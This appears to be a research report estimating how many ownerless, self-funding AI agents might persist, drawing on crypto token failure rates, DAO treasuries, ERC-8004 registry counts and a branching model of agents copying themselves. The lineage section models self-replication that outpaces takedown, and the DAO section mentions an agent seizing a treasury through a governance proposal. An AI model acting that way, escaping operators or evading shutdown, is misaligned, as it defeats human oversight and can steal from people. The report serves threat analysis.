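The price-tracking company CoinGecko counts a crypto coin or token as failed if it was once listed on the company's GeckoTerminal site, had at least one trade and is no longer actively traded (Lee, *Dead Coins*). By December 31, 2025, 53.2% of listed coins and tokens had failed. However, the yearly counts add up to 13.4 million failures, which is 66% of the 20.2 million projects that Lee says were listed, so the true share is probably between a half and two thirds. It would be higher if Lee had included tokens that never "graduated" from pump.fun, a site for creating joke tokens.

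How many tokens count as abandoned depends heavily on the definition. *MemeChain* (2026) measured the time from first to last transaction for 31,797 joke tokens, and found that 15.5% had their last transaction within 30 days of their first, and 5.7% within a day. It had only three months of data on the newest tokens, so it is weak evidence of how many last a year.

When a token fails, trading usually stops but the contract keeps working. It still records who owns the token, and holders can still send the token to each other. Lee reports that 11.6 million tokens failed in 2025, 7.7 million of them in the fourth quarter, and largely blames a market crash on October 10. The crash drove away buyers but left the contracts intact, so a token could start trading again if buyers came back. An agent that lost its buyers could wait for them only until its reserves ran out.

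Older data weakly suggest that higher running costs make projects less likely to survive. *Blockchain Lifecycle Prediction* (2026) describes a survival analysis by Gatabazi and colleagues, which found that coins with their own blockchains had a higher risk of collapse than tokens on existing ones such as Ethereum. A coin with its own blockchain needs people to run a network of computers just for it, while a token shares a network that others already maintain. The two groups may also differ in other ways, so running costs may not explain the gap. Projects with a known headquarters also survived better, which is some evidence that having an identifiable owner helps.

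### Contracts that last without an owner

The original Uniswap exchange contracts, now called v1, have kept working for years with nobody in charge. Each one holds a pool of ether and one other crypto token, and prices trades by the same rule as the crypto-token pools described earlier. Traders pay a 0.3% fee, which goes to the pool's depositors. When Uniswap Labs introduced a replacement, it said in *Uniswap v2 Mainnet Launch* (2020) that v1 would "continue functioning for as long as Ethereum exists".

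So far it has. According to DefiLlama, which tracks such services, the pools held $2.9 million on November 17, 2026, eight years after launch. Traders had exchanged $1.75 million through them in the previous 30 days and paid $5,244 in fees. Those fees would cover about 90 of the hourly agents budgeted earlier. But v1 keeps none of the fees, and if it kept them, the depositors would have little reason to stay.

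These figures are also a small fraction of what v1 once had. Its pools held $83 million in February 2020 and $5.6 million by the end of that year. Uniswap Labs had released v2 in May, with a tool for moving deposits across, and most of v1's customers left for the better product even though v1 worked exactly as before. DefiLlama puts the money in v2 at $679 million.

v1 is a cleaner example of ownerless software than its successors. Uniswap states in its documentation that nobody can pause the contracts or change their behaviour, but that its governance can divert part of the trading fees. Aragon's *UNI* shows that holders of the UNI token control the fee settings of v2, v3 and v4 by voting. Since December 28, 2025, 17% of v2's fees on Ethereum have gone towards buying and destroying UNI, while v1 has never produced revenue for anyone but its depositors. Even v1 gets some outside help, though,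 because Uniswap still lets people reach it through the company's website and wallet.

Nobody can repair v1 either, and code that never changes can become unsafe when something around it changes. In 2019 a team at Consensys, an Ethereum software company, found a flaw that would let an attacker re-enter a pool during a trade, before the pool had updated its balances. No token at the time made this attack possible. After the imBTC token launched, an attacker used it in April 2020 to take $220,000 from its pool.

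v1 has lasted because people still want to swap tokens, the rules for doing so need no upkeep, and each trader pays for their own transaction. The wider data also suggest that simplicity helps. In *Not All State is Equal*, contracts that stored no data and were used beyond one block had a median span of 1.2 years, compared with 14.6 days for those that did store data. Many of them are simple forwarders and helpers that never need to move their data to a new version.

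However, heavy use does not show that a contract is ownerless. Jin, Liu and Monperrus found that the three contracts with the most other contracts depending on them are all mutable, meaning that somebody can change how they behave.

### Keepers

Chainlink's *What Is Scheduled Smart Contract Execution?* explains that a contract can't check a clock or start itself, and does nothing until it receives a transaction. v1 can rely on traders to send transactions, but a lending contract has to sell a borrower's collateral when its price falls too far, and the borrower doesn't want to trigger that sale. Such contracts depend on *keepers*, outsiders who send the necessary transaction, usually for a reward. *SoK* (2021), a survey of decentralised finance, describes keepers as the standard way to keep these systems up to date.

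Keepers act only when it pays. *StableSims* (2022), a simulation of the lending service MakerDAO, assumes that they start a sale only if

reward > transaction fee

so a fixed reward that is ample on a quiet day may attract nobody when fees surge. Chainlink's *Why Does Your Automation Infrastructure Need To Be Decentralized, Not Just Distributed?* makes the same point about bounties set too low, though Chainlink sells a competing service.

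Keepers can also fail when a contract most depends on them. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) reports that when ether fell by 43% in March 2020, the Ethereum network became congested and MakerDAO's bots malfunctioned. The study found an average of only 1.99 bidders per auction, so there was little competition even in normal times.

Hiring a company to do the job makes the contract dependent on one supplier again. *Integration of Chainlink CRE into Aave Robot* describes how people had to move some of the lending service Aave's tasks to Chainlink when the automation service Gelato was closing. OpenZeppelin (2025) announced that it would close Defender, another platform for running contracts, on July 1, 2026. An ownerless contract can't sign up with a new supplier, so a bounty open to anyone is safer for it.

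### What carries over to AI agents

| Finding about contracts | Does it apply to agents? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Most get little use after launch | Probably | Both are cheap to copy and launch |
| A few get most of the use | Probably | Customers tend to return to services they know |
| Demand can collapse for many at once | Yes | Agents in one market share customers |
| Some run for years without repairs | Much less | Companies retire models and close hosts |
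| Unused ones survive | No, unless storage is free | Agents pay for hosting while they wait |

The survival curve suggests that demand for most ownerless agents would not last a year. The estimate of 13% is probably too high for the share that could cover their costs with what customers pay, because a contract needs only occasional use to count as surviving, while the hourly agent would have to earn $701 in that year. Agents could do better than this because they can look for new customers or change what they sell, which an ordinary contract can't do. An agent with enough savings could also get through a year without customers.

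The contract data apply best to an agent built like Costanza, whose treasury and rules are in a smart contract. Its code would survive years of neglect at no cost, as v1's has. But the people who run its model are keepers, and they must pay for a GPU as well as a transaction fee. Its reverse auction lets the reward rise with those costs, up to what the treasury can pay.

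## What DAO treasuries show about money without an owner

Unlike an ordinary smart contract, a DAO has to pay people and suppliers. It pays them from pooled money governed partly by code, and much of this happens on a public blockchain. DAO treasuries therefore offer the closest existing evidence of how an ownerless agent's reserves might fare. The main difference is that people still vote on a DAO's spending, do its work, and can close it and share out what is left.

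### How a DAO holds and spends money

Most DAOs keep their money in smart-contract accounts, according to Keyrock, a crypto trading firm that sells services to such treasuries. A common type is the *multisignature wallet*, which pays out only when a set number of people have signed. A typical payment takes four steps:

1. Someone publishes a proposal, such as an annual budget.
2. Holders of the DAO's crypto token vote, usually in proportion to how many tokens they own. The result counts only if enough tokens take part, a minimum called the *quorum*.
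3. A *timelock* delays the approved payment for a fixed period, so that people who object have time to react.
4. The contract makes the payment automatically, or the wallet's signers make it.

It matters whether code or people release the money in the last step. Rikken, Janssen and Kwee (2023), in *Governance impacts of blockchain-based decentralized autonomous organizations*, count a DAO as autonomous only if its contracts carry out the results of votes automatically. Otherwise a few people, or even one, could depart from the holders' decision.

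Balancer, a decentralised exchange, would probably fail this test because its money depends on signatures and company law as well as code. Seven people hold keys to its main treasury wallet, and five of them must sign each payment. A Cayman Islands foundation with no shareholders acts for the DAO, and its directors are legally bound to carry out the token holders' votes, as danielmk, 0xDanko and colleagues explain in *Operational Restructuring for Balancer*.

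### How much DAOs hold, and in what

It is unclear how many DAOs have any money. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) started with all 7,864 organisations on Tally, a site for running DAO votes. Removing test, mock and deprecated entries, among others, left 2,295, of which 636 had their own interchangeable voting tokens. The final sample was only 54, largely because the study had to reliably match each DAO to a token with a market price. The other 582 were therefore not necessarily inactive or broke.

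The most widely cited total for DAO treasuries comes from the tracking site DeepDAO. Rikken and colleagues quote it as more than $24 billion in April 2023, and Davó and colleagues (2025) quote $24 billion for February 2024. Keyrock has newer and more detailed figures, but only for 25 large treasuries, which held $5.6 billion in February 2026. They averaged $224 million, and 13 of them held more than $100 million. Most DAO treasuries are probably much smaller. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) reports treasuries ranging from $1 million to billions of dollars.

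| | Treasury, early 2026 | Share in its own crypto token | Share in stablecoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | $1.05 billion | 99.9% | about 0% |
| Gnosis | about $195 million | 76.3% | 4.4% |
| Aave | $125 million | 41% | 33% |
| All 25 DAOs | $5.6 billion | about 80% | 4.1% |

Keyrock gives the share of treasury assets held in the DAOs' own tokens as 80% in one place and 86% in another. It may also have an interest in making these treasuries look badly managed, since it sells treasury management services. But under either figure, most of the assets were in the DAOs' own tokens, and eleven of the 25 DAOs held less than 1% in stablecoins.

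Counting these tokens at their market price is misleading, because it is like a company counting its own unsold shares as savings. The tokens can raise money if investors want them, but they are worth least when the DAO is in trouble. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that Uniswap's treasury held 37.1% of all the UNI tokens ever issued.

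### How long the money would last

Balancer publishes its spending and holdings. In September 2025, the DAO approved a budget of $2.87 million a year. It collected about $290,000 a year in revenue, which left an annual deficit of about $2.6 million. *DAO Treasury Assets Migration*, by Xeonus, listed $5.6 million in the DAO's main wallets on June 16, 2025, including $2.76 million in BAL, Balancer's own token. The table divides those holdings by the deficit.

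| What counts as reserves | Amount | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at market prices | $5.60 million | 26 months |
| Everything, after BAL falls by 50% | $4.22 million | 19 months |
| Everything, after BAL falls by 80% | $3.39 million | 16 months |
| Everything except BAL | $2.84 million | 13 months |
| Stablecoins and ether-linked assets | $0.73 million | 3 months |

The last row is too strict, because Balancer could also have sold some of its other assets, including about $1 million deposited in trading pools. These wallets did not hold the whole treasury. danielmk and colleagues put the full runway at just under four years.

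We can compare the reserves of the three DAOs in the earlier table by how long each could pay $1.9 million a year, the smaller budget that Balancer adopted in 2026. This does not predict when they will run out of money, because their own costs and revenues are different.

| | At face value | Stablecoins and major assets only |
|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | 553 years | at most 7 months |
| Gnosis | 103 years | at least 4.5 years |
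| Aave | 66 years | 34 years |

Uniswap looks by far the safest at face value, but it has the shortest runway, seven months, if it doesn't sell its own token, UNI. It could sell UNI to keep going, but a large sale would push the price down.

A typical treasury loses value quickly when the DAO's token falls. If 80% of the treasury is in a token that drops by 80%, the treasury shrinks by 64%, and so does its runway if costs and revenue stay the same. Drops this large are common. Keyrock found that in February 2026 the average treasury was worth 79.6% less than at its peak, and that treasuries had spent 57% of roughly the previous four years at less than half their previous high. Revenue often falls at the same time, because whatever drives away a DAO's customers also drives away buyers of its token.

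DAOs could protect themselves by selling some tokens while prices are high, but the people who vote on such a sale hold the same token and don't want its price to fall. An agent that had issued a crypto token could sell part of its holdings early without this conflict, because it does not have to obey token holders.

Few of these DAOs could fund themselves from investment income either. Keyrock estimates that the 25 together earn about $6.6 million a year on their holdings, a return of 0.12%, and that 15 of them earn nothing.

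### How often DAOs go quiet

Rikken and colleagues collected more than 6,000 projects that called themselves DAOs by the end of 2021. Many were experiments, some with "test" in their names. Only 1,635 were running and carried out votes automatically. The final sample was 220 that the researchers had measured at least twice, 6 to 18 months apart, and that had more than ten lifetime activities, counting both transactions in or out and proposals that holders could vote on.

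Between the two measurements, 130 of the 220 DAOs stayed active and the other 90, or 41%, had at most one activity. If DAOs go quiet at a constant rate, between 35% and 70% stay active for a year, depending on how far apart the measurements were. That is higher than the rough estimate of 28% for smart contracts that people used beyond a single block. But the study only included DAOs that had already been busy, and it counted a DAO as quiet whether it received one stray payment or none.

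Among DAOs that gave every member an equal vote, 74% stayed active, compared with 56% of those that weighted votes by tokens or reputation. DAOs that offered no financial or other reward for taking part also stayed active more often than those whose members hoped their tokens would rise in value (71% against 55%). This may be because people who join for profit leave when the profit disappears. But the evidence is weak. The voting rule accounted for only about 2% of the variation in activity levels, and it was the only one of 13 effects in that analysis to pass the usual 5% significance test. With 13 independent tests, there is about an even chance that at least one would pass by luck.

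DL News reported that the numbers of proposals and voters also fell sharply at several major DAOs in 2025. A DAO can become less active without running short of money. Rikken and colleagues measured activity, not solvency, so their 90 quiet DAOs could include some with empty treasuries and others whose members had lost interest.

### Closing before the money runs out

Balancer shows how a DAO can plan to close with years of funding left. In November 2025, attackers took almost $130 million from its trading pools. The company that founded Balancer shut down, and in 2026 the DAO planned to cut its team from about 25 to 12.5 full-time posts and keep all the exchange's fees. danielmk and colleagues expected these changes to reduce the yearly deficit to about $700,000 and extend the runway to about nine years.

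On September 14, 2026, Marcus Hardt, the chief executive of Balancer Labs, proposed closing Balancer anyway. Harrison (2026), in *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*, reported that Balancer had $9 million left, enough to cover the planned deficit for almost 13 years. Hardt said the cost cuts had worked but revenue had not grown, and that "every month of waiting is spent from the treasury". Under his plan, token holders would vote in late September, the pools would allow only withdrawals from October 30, and BAL holders would receive the treasury in proportion to their holdings. Token holders would decide in a later vote what to do with the DAO's other assets.

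Balancer's earlier restructuring also included a plan to end the reward system that a separate project, Aura, depended on. *Proposal*, a post on Aura's forum, said the economics of that system had been getting worse for some time, and projected that future returns to holders who had locked up their Aura tokens would be lower than the cost of running Aura. It recommended closing Aura and sharing its treasury among token holders.

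Abracadabra was closer to failing financially. Its stablecoin, Magic Internet Money, had lost its link to the dollar. In September 2026 the project proposed "an orderly wind down" and blamed a series of security incidents for leaving the coin with "no viable path back to parity". Only two votes had come in by the afternoon of the last day (Harrison, 2026, *Abracadabra blames hacks for shutdown amid ‘looting’ claims*). The proposal passed in October on a second attempt, after the DAO had cut the quorum from 3 billion to 300 million of its SPELL tokens. Those 300 million tokens were worth only about $26,000 (Harrison, 2026, *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*), although the project had once held over $6 billion in deposits.

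Balancer and Aura suggest that DAOs can shut down before their money runs out. In Hopenhayn's model of competition, a firm that leaves the market gets nothing, but a DAO's members get a share of the treasury when it closes, so they have a reason to close it before the money is gone. An ownerless agent with the same reserves and prospects would have nobody to pay out, and would probably keep going until it ran out of money or something else stopped it. It might therefore last longer than a DAO, but it could spend years of savings on a service that nobody wanted.

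### Whether idle treasuries could fund agents

Funding agents would cost a large DAO little. Running 100 of the hourly agents budgeted earlier would cost about $70,000 a year, or two weeks of Balancer's reduced budget. The 25 DAOs in Keyrock's sample hold about $230 million in stablecoins, enough to endow about 13,000 such agents at a 4% real return. The DAOs' current investment income alone would pay for about 9,400.

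Persuading the holders would be harder. To create an ownerless agent, they would have to permanently give up any claim to the money. The closure plans at Balancer and Aura suggest that holders would rather have it themselves. If a DAO approved an agent's budget every few months, it would remain the agent's sponsor. If it could also change the agent's instructions or shut it down, it would be the agent's operator.

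A DAO is more likely to support an agent that it controls and expects to profit from. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) describes Botto, an "autonomous AI artist" that has made millions of dollars selling its work as NFTs (crypto tokens that each represent a particular item). An AI project attached to a DAO can therefore make money, although some of Botto's buyers may have been paying for the novelty, as with Truth Terminal. Botto is not ownerless, however, because a DAO manages it.

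Costanza, the agent whose treasury and rules are in a smart contract, would be easier to endow. It accepts donations, so a DAO could fund it with a single vote and have no further role.

The money in abandoned DAOs is harder to reach. If too few holders vote to meet the quorum, nobody can approve a payment, and the funds may stay there indefinitely. They can also attract thieves. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reported that the exchange Binance helped stop a suspicious proposal that threatened a DAO's $1.2 million treasury, less than 48 hours before it could take effect. The DAO had set a low threshold for submitting proposals. An ownerless agent could attempt a similar takeover, but that would be theft, and companies such as Binance would try to stop it.

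## How many registered agents are alive

The closest thing to a census of AI agents is the set of registrations under ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registering them. ASPERN, a website that tracks agents' funds and payments, counted 2,358,039 registrations at the end of November 2026. Probably only a small fraction of these belong to running agents, because registering takes one cheap transaction and the entry remains after the agent stops.

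The table shows how many registrations meet each requirement for a persistent agent. The May figures come from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which covers every registration up to May 13, 2026 on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, a low-fee blockchain started by the exchange Binance. The totals are calculated from the paper's percentages for each blockchain.

| Test | Best figure | Share of May registrations |
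|---|---|---|
| Registered | 173,473 (May) | 100% |
| Has a valid, readable file | about 98,000 (May) | 57% |
| File also declares a service | about 12,000 (May) | 7% |
| Fairly complete file, and activity after setup | about 1,600 (May) | 0.9% |
| Service responds | 279 to 613 of 2,088 hosts (November) | Unknown |
| Earns revenue | No count | Unknown |
| Earns more than it costs | No count | Unknown |
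| Has no operator | No count | Unknown |

### From a registration to a declared service

In May, 83% of registrations on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file describing the agent, compared with 29% on Ethereum and 27% on Base. Most of these files listed nothing that a customer could use. Only 4% of registrations on BNB Smart Chain, 3% on Ethereum and 15% on Base had both a valid file and at least one service.

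The abstract of *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* calls these services live, but the methods section describes only retrieving the files and reading which services they declared. It doesn't describe testing whether the services worked, and a file can still list a service that has closed.

On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 registrations, or 48% of the total, and the largest created 182. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* put the batch share at 61% by June 9, presumably under a broader definition. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain.

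A wallet with thousands of registrations doesn't necessarily operate thousands of agents. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 registrations on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Platforms like this register agents for their users, who may or may not run them.

The earliest registrations contained especially little usable information. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that the first 10,000 all appeared within 7.7 hours on January 29, 2026 and belonged to 394 wallets. Of the 10,000 registrations, 2,144 included an address for a file, but only 72 of those addresses led to a readable file. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, used the same data and found 67 agents with a declared service. Only 19 agents had a readable file, a service, feedback and a registration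 on another blockchain. Later registrations more often had valid files, so these launch-day registrations are a poor guide to them.

Few owners seem to register an agent early and build it later. In May, 37% of registrations on Base still had no link to a file, as did the 53% on Ethereum mentioned earlier. Among agents that got a link after registering, 92% on Ethereum, 93% on BNB Smart Chain and 84% on Base got it within a day. A registration that is still empty after a day will probably stay empty, although the data cover less than four months and would miss longer delays.

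### Why the totals disagree

Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registrations on 26 blockchains on August 3, 2026. Their totals for Ethereum and Base were lower than those from May.

| Blockchain | May 13 | August 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29,172 |
| Base | 50,985 | 40,591 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 238,206 |

The falls probably come from different counting methods. They don't mean that agents died, since an agent that stops running keeps its registration. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* counted registration events on the blockchains themselves, while Jin and colleagues took summary totals from a public registry service. They don't explain which registrations that service includes. They cite the registry explorer 8004scan, but its documentation page, AltLayer's *8004 scan*, gives no counting rule either. A service like this could miss some registrations or filter them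 out.

Other counts support this explanation. OB-David found 34,019 registrations on Ethereum on June 9, and Quicknode, which sells blockchain data, listed 34,808 about six days later in *ERC-8004 Agents on Ethereum Mainnet*. Registrations on Ethereum were therefore still rising after May, and the August total probably leaves out at least 5,600 Ethereum registrations. The registry on Base numbers agents in sequence, and an undated page of Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* shows a new agent numbered 95,658.

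The totals grew much faster in the autumn. ASPERN's *Where agents are being paid* gave 588,846 registrations in October, a quarter of the figure at the end of November. Meanwhile, the number with a readable description stored on the blockchain rose only from about 200,000 to 210,000. There were almost as many new owners as new registrations, which could mean that scripts created a new wallet for each registration or that a platform signed up its users. Part of the rise may also have come from ASPERN extending its coverage, because it called the October figure registrations "read" and the November figure a "live count".

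### Whether the services respond

On November 30, ASPERN contacted 2,088 hosts to test whether agents' servers respond. Of these, 613 (29%) returned a response of any kind, and 279 (13%) returned a code meaning success. A probe five days earlier, reported in ASPERN's *Agents in vaults*, had a success rate of 14%.

The true share of working hosts is probably between 13% and 29%. The 29% includes servers that returned only an error. The 13% excludes any server that correctly answered an unpaid request with x402's "Payment Required" code, which does not count as a success.

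These percentages don't show how many agents are running, because one host may serve a single agent or thousands. ASPERN counts 17,109 agents whose hosts don't respond. Even a host that responds may only be serving a web page for an agent whose loop stopped long ago.

### Activity and revenue

Jin and colleagues found that 74% of the 605 sampled wallets described earlier were active. Applying that rate to all 386,665 registrations would give about 284,000 active agents, which is far too many. The sample included only agents that advertised tools for other software, which made up 5.4% of registrations. These agents were probably more active than the rest, because their owners had made the effort to set up a service.

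The 74% overstates the active share even for this group, because the researchers sampled three blockchains separately and Celo, the least active, was underrepresented. Celo had 52% of the tool-advertising agents on the three blockchains but only 31% of the sampled wallets. Weighting each blockchain by its number of such agents lowers the active share to about 63%.

The test for activity was also easy to pass. ERC-8004 sets an agent's wallet to its owner's address by default, so the transaction that registered the agent could count as activity.

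*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* looked for signs of upkeep instead. It classed 0.9% of registrations, nearly all on Base, as "genuine", meaning they had fairly complete files and some activity after setup, such as an updated record or a reply to a review. This is a better sign of a serious project than a wallet transaction, but a poor test for ownerless agents, which could work for months without touching their registrations. A person could also update the record of an agent that no longer runs.

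In a post, OB-David classed 97% of the agents on Ethereum as inactive "zombies". About 95% had never received feedback, but customers don't have to leave any. A reader of the post also pointed out that much of what agents do happens off the blockchain.

There is less evidence on revenue, and no study compares registered agents' revenue with their costs. On Base, the agents whose x402 income researchers could trace had received a median of 70 cents and a mean of $16.74 over about 99 days. The hourly agent budgeted earlier would have cost $190 to run over that time. The researchers don't say how many agents these figures cover, and they left out payments to shared wallets, so we can't tell how many registered agents earn anything.

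### Fake reviews and templates

A recent review doesn't reliably show that an agent was running, because the reviewer may not be a real customer. ERC-8004 lets any address except the agent's owner or authorised operator leave a review without proof of purchase. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that at least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a task. Reviews are also cheap to leave, typically costing 0.27 cents in fees on Base.

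One operator on Base funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. Of those wallets, 79 never sent another transaction. To find such groups, researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They flagged 91% of reviewers on Base, 74% on Ethereum and 59% on BNB Smart Chain. Without the flagged reviews, the number of agents with any rating falls from 34,461 to about 6,000. The method may flag too many reviewers, because strangers who withdrew their first funds from the same exchange could look connected.

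Newer data show a similar pattern. By the end of November, ASPERN had read 911,582 ratings. Ten addresses had written 34% of them, and 92% of rated agents had exactly one rater.

Many agents are registered from templates, so the number of registrations overstates the number of distinct agents. In the May data, the 98,702 agents with usable descriptions had only 14,530 different texts between them, and the 50 most common texts covered 77% of those agents. Quicknode's list of the ten newest registrations included two called "Ave.ai Trading Agent" and several with names like "Ethgiy0taxmpt". Some entries are not agents in the ordinary sense. For example, Quicknode lists one as active although its description is a profile of 8004scan's social-media account.

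Agents that share a template may still be real, since a company could give each customer a working copy of the same product. But that company may be able to change or stop every copy, so thousands of registrations could depend on a single operator. Registering the same agent on several blockchains seems to inflate the total much less. Only 629 agents, or 0.4%, have files that list such registrations, although this count would miss any agents without readable files.

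### Agents outside the registry

Counts of registrations also miss agents, because an agent can hold money and sell services without registering. In the month that Jin and colleagues studied, addresses that received x402 payments on Base outnumbered the registered agents they counted there by more than two to one, though many of those addresses belonged to companies. Of the 97,593 addresses that had ever made an agent payment, ASPERN could link only 916 to a named agent.

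Even a registered agent can look idle while earning money. The Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) holds a client's payment until the work is done, then sends it to an address recorded for that job. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no overlap between these addresses and the wallets agents had declared under ERC-8004.

Other platforms have their own counts, which measure very different things.

| Population | Count | What the count measures |
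|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, a social network for agents | 1.5 million | Agents registered by early 2026, as the site reported |
| Virtuals, a launch site for agent-themed crypto tokens | over 17,000 | Tokens launched since November 2024 |
| Automated investment vaults | 2,405 | Vaults declared as software-run, or on a site built for them |
| ACP | 1,687 | Listed suppliers |
| Cardano, a separate blockchain | 186 | Registrations that nobody has cancelled |
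| Olas, a network where agents do paid tasks | 158 | Suppliers that deliver work |

The Moltbook figure comes from Nevermined, which sells payment software for agents, and the Virtuals figure comes from RNWY, another company in the field. The other figures come from ASPERN. RNWY calls about 90% of the Virtuals tokens dead because a tracking site follows only 1,748 of them. This measures attention from traders better than it measures survival, because people can trade a token whose agent never worked, and an agent can keep working after people lose interest in its token.

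None of these counts separates ownerless agents from operated ones, and most of the agents probably have operators. ASPERN has identified 469 operators behind software-run vaults. The 2,405 vaults in the table hold $672,200, an average of about $280 each, and that money may belong to depositors rather than any agent.

Copies of self-hosted programs such as OpenClaw are harder to count, because people can run them on their own computers without registering them. Each copy starts with an operator, but it could become ownerless if the operator abandoned it on a rented server and gave up any claim to its assets.

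It is hard to say whether ownerless agents would be more or less likely to register than others. Registration helps customers find an agent but also makes it more visible to thieves and to authorities that might want to shut it down.

### Where the data stop

No survey has tried to count registered agents without operators, and the registry data isn't enough to identify them. Every registration has an owner's address, but that address may belong to a person, a platform, a smart contract or the agent itself. One Olas contract holds 605 registrations, each linked to a different service. A match between an agent's wallet and its owner's address doesn't show whether the agent has an operator, because the two match by default.

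Finding candidates would require checking individual agents' keys, code and income. Costanza, whose treasury is in a smart contract, is a plausible candidate, but it launched only in May 2026 and still accepts donations.

The registry is also too new to show whether any agent has lasted a year without support, because it opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026.

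## How many persistent agents may exist

Nobody has confirmed that even one persistent agent exists. An estimate has to start from how many agents people launch and how long those agents last. When both are steady,

agents alive = launches per year × average life in years

If people launch 10,000 agents a year and they last 25 days on average, about 685 are running at any time (10,000 × 25 ÷ 365). The 25-day figure is solido's runway on $30.

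Now suppose that 1% of the 10,000 have an endowment and last exactly ten years.

| | Launched per year | Life | Alive at any time | Alive for over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 9,900 | 25 days on average | 678 | almost none |
| Endowed agents | 100 | 10 years | 1,000 | 900 |

The endowed agents are 1% of launches but 60% of the agents alive, because each lasts 146 times as long as an ordinary one. They also make up practically all the persistent agents. If ordinary agents die at a constant rate, only about one in two million lasts a year. Launching twice as many ordinary agents would add 678 agents to the total but no persistent ones, whereas endowing another 100 agents a year would add 900 persistent agents.

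These are long-run figures. Only 400 endowed agents would exist after four years, so a forecast for 2030 has to track each year's agents separately.

### When copying makes a population grow

An agent that copies itself launches new agents without a new human sponsor. An original agent and all its descendants form a *lineage*. If each member makes copies at a rate *b* and dies at a rate *d*, the lineage grows on average only when *b* is greater than *d*. Qu and colleagues give a similar condition, that agents must start copies faster than others take them down. But a lineage must also replace members that run out of money or lose their model.

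Even a lineage that grows on average can die out early through bad luck. Let *q* be the chance that the lineage of a single agent eventually dies out. The first thing that happens to the agent is either death, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or a copy, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). After a copy there are two agents, and both of their lineages have to die out, which has a chance of *q*². So

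*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*)

This has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*. The second applies if *b* is greater than *d*, and otherwise extinction is certain. With *n* founders, all *n* lineages have to die out, so the chance is

(*d*/*b*)^*n*

The table shows this chance for agents that last 50 days on average.

| Average time between copies | 1 founder | 5 founders | 20 founders |
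|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 40% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 40 days | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 45 days | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 50 days or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The formula assumes that agents die independently. Twenty founders that all depend on one company could die on the same day, so having more of them would help much less than the table suggests.

Splitting savings among copies doesn't protect a lineage against a shortage of customers. In the earlier model of irregular income, an agent with reserves *W* runs out of money with probability exp(−*kW*). If *n* copies each get *W*/*n*, the probability that they all run out is exp(−*kW*/*n*)^*n*, which also equals exp(−*kW*). This is true even if copying is free and every copy wins as many jobs as the original. Copies do help against theft or the loss of a host, if these events affect each copy separately.

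Limited revenue eventually stops the growth. Suppose *N* agents share a daily revenue of *R*, each costs *c* a day to run, and each spends everything left over on copies that cost *F*. Then

*b* = (*R*/*N* − *c*) ÷ *F*

As *N* rises, each agent earns less and takes longer to afford a copy. Growth stops when *b* = *d*, which gives *N* = *R*/(*c* + *dF*). This is the carrying capacity worked out earlier, since 1/*d* is the average life. In the invented market with revenue of $10,000 a day, 1,000 agents would each have $5 a day left over and could afford a $100 copy every 20 days, so after deaths their number would grow by 3% a day. At 1,430 agents, each would have $2 a day left over and could afford a copy every 50 days, just enough to replace those that die.

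A lineage can last for years with hardly any persistent members. A parent that funds a copy is its sponsor, so the copy counts as persistent only if it lasts a year after the parent's final payment. If agents live for 50 days on average, only about one in 1,500 lasts that long, and the lineage of 1,430 would include about one persistent agent at any time. Someone trying to shut the lineage down would care more about its total size, but the estimate below counts individual agents.

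### What x402 revenue could support

In the month that Jin and colleagues studied, x402 payments on Base averaged about $21,300 a day. Dividing this by an agent's daily cost gives the largest number of agents those payments could support. The last column assumes that ownerless agents receive 1% of the money, which is a guess because nobody has measured their share.

| Daily cost of each agent | Agents supported by all the revenue | Agents supported by 1% |
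|---|---|---|
| $1 | 21,300 | 213 |
| $1.92 (hourly agent) | 11,100 | 111 |
| $5.81 (all-day agent, cheap model) | 3,670 | 37 |
| $30 | 710 | 7 |
| $59.48 (all-day agent, Opus 5.5) | 358 | 4 |

The number of buyers also limits how many agents can persist. The 16,892 buyers spent an average of $37.83 each in the month, so an hourly agent would need the entire monthly spending of one and a half average buyers.

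These ceilings leave out income from freelance work, trading, gifts and token sales. They exclude USDC that customers send straight to an agent's wallet too, because Jin and colleagues counted only USDC payments that went through known facilitators on Base. The market could also recover towards its late-2025 peak of over $2.7 million a day.

Other omissions make the ceilings too high. If half the payments were wash trades, every figure in the table would halve. The calculation also assumes that agents share the money equally and ignores the cost of replacing those that stop running.

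Endowed agents don't need customers, so the ceiling doesn't apply to them. The estimate therefore counts them separately from agents that depend on their earnings.

### The assumptions

By definition, a persistent agent has gone at least a year without support. An agent that counts at the end of 2027 must have received its last support by the end of 2026, so nearly all the agents that could count then already exist. A boom in launches during 2027 would not raise the count until 2028.

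Call an agent *released* when it has no operator or owner and has received its last support. For each year's releases,

persistent agents = agents released × share that can pay their way × chance of surviving other causes of death

The estimate adds up the results for every year that ended at least a year before the date in question. It assumes that all of a year's agents were released on the last day of that year, which slightly overstates how many survive.

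| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
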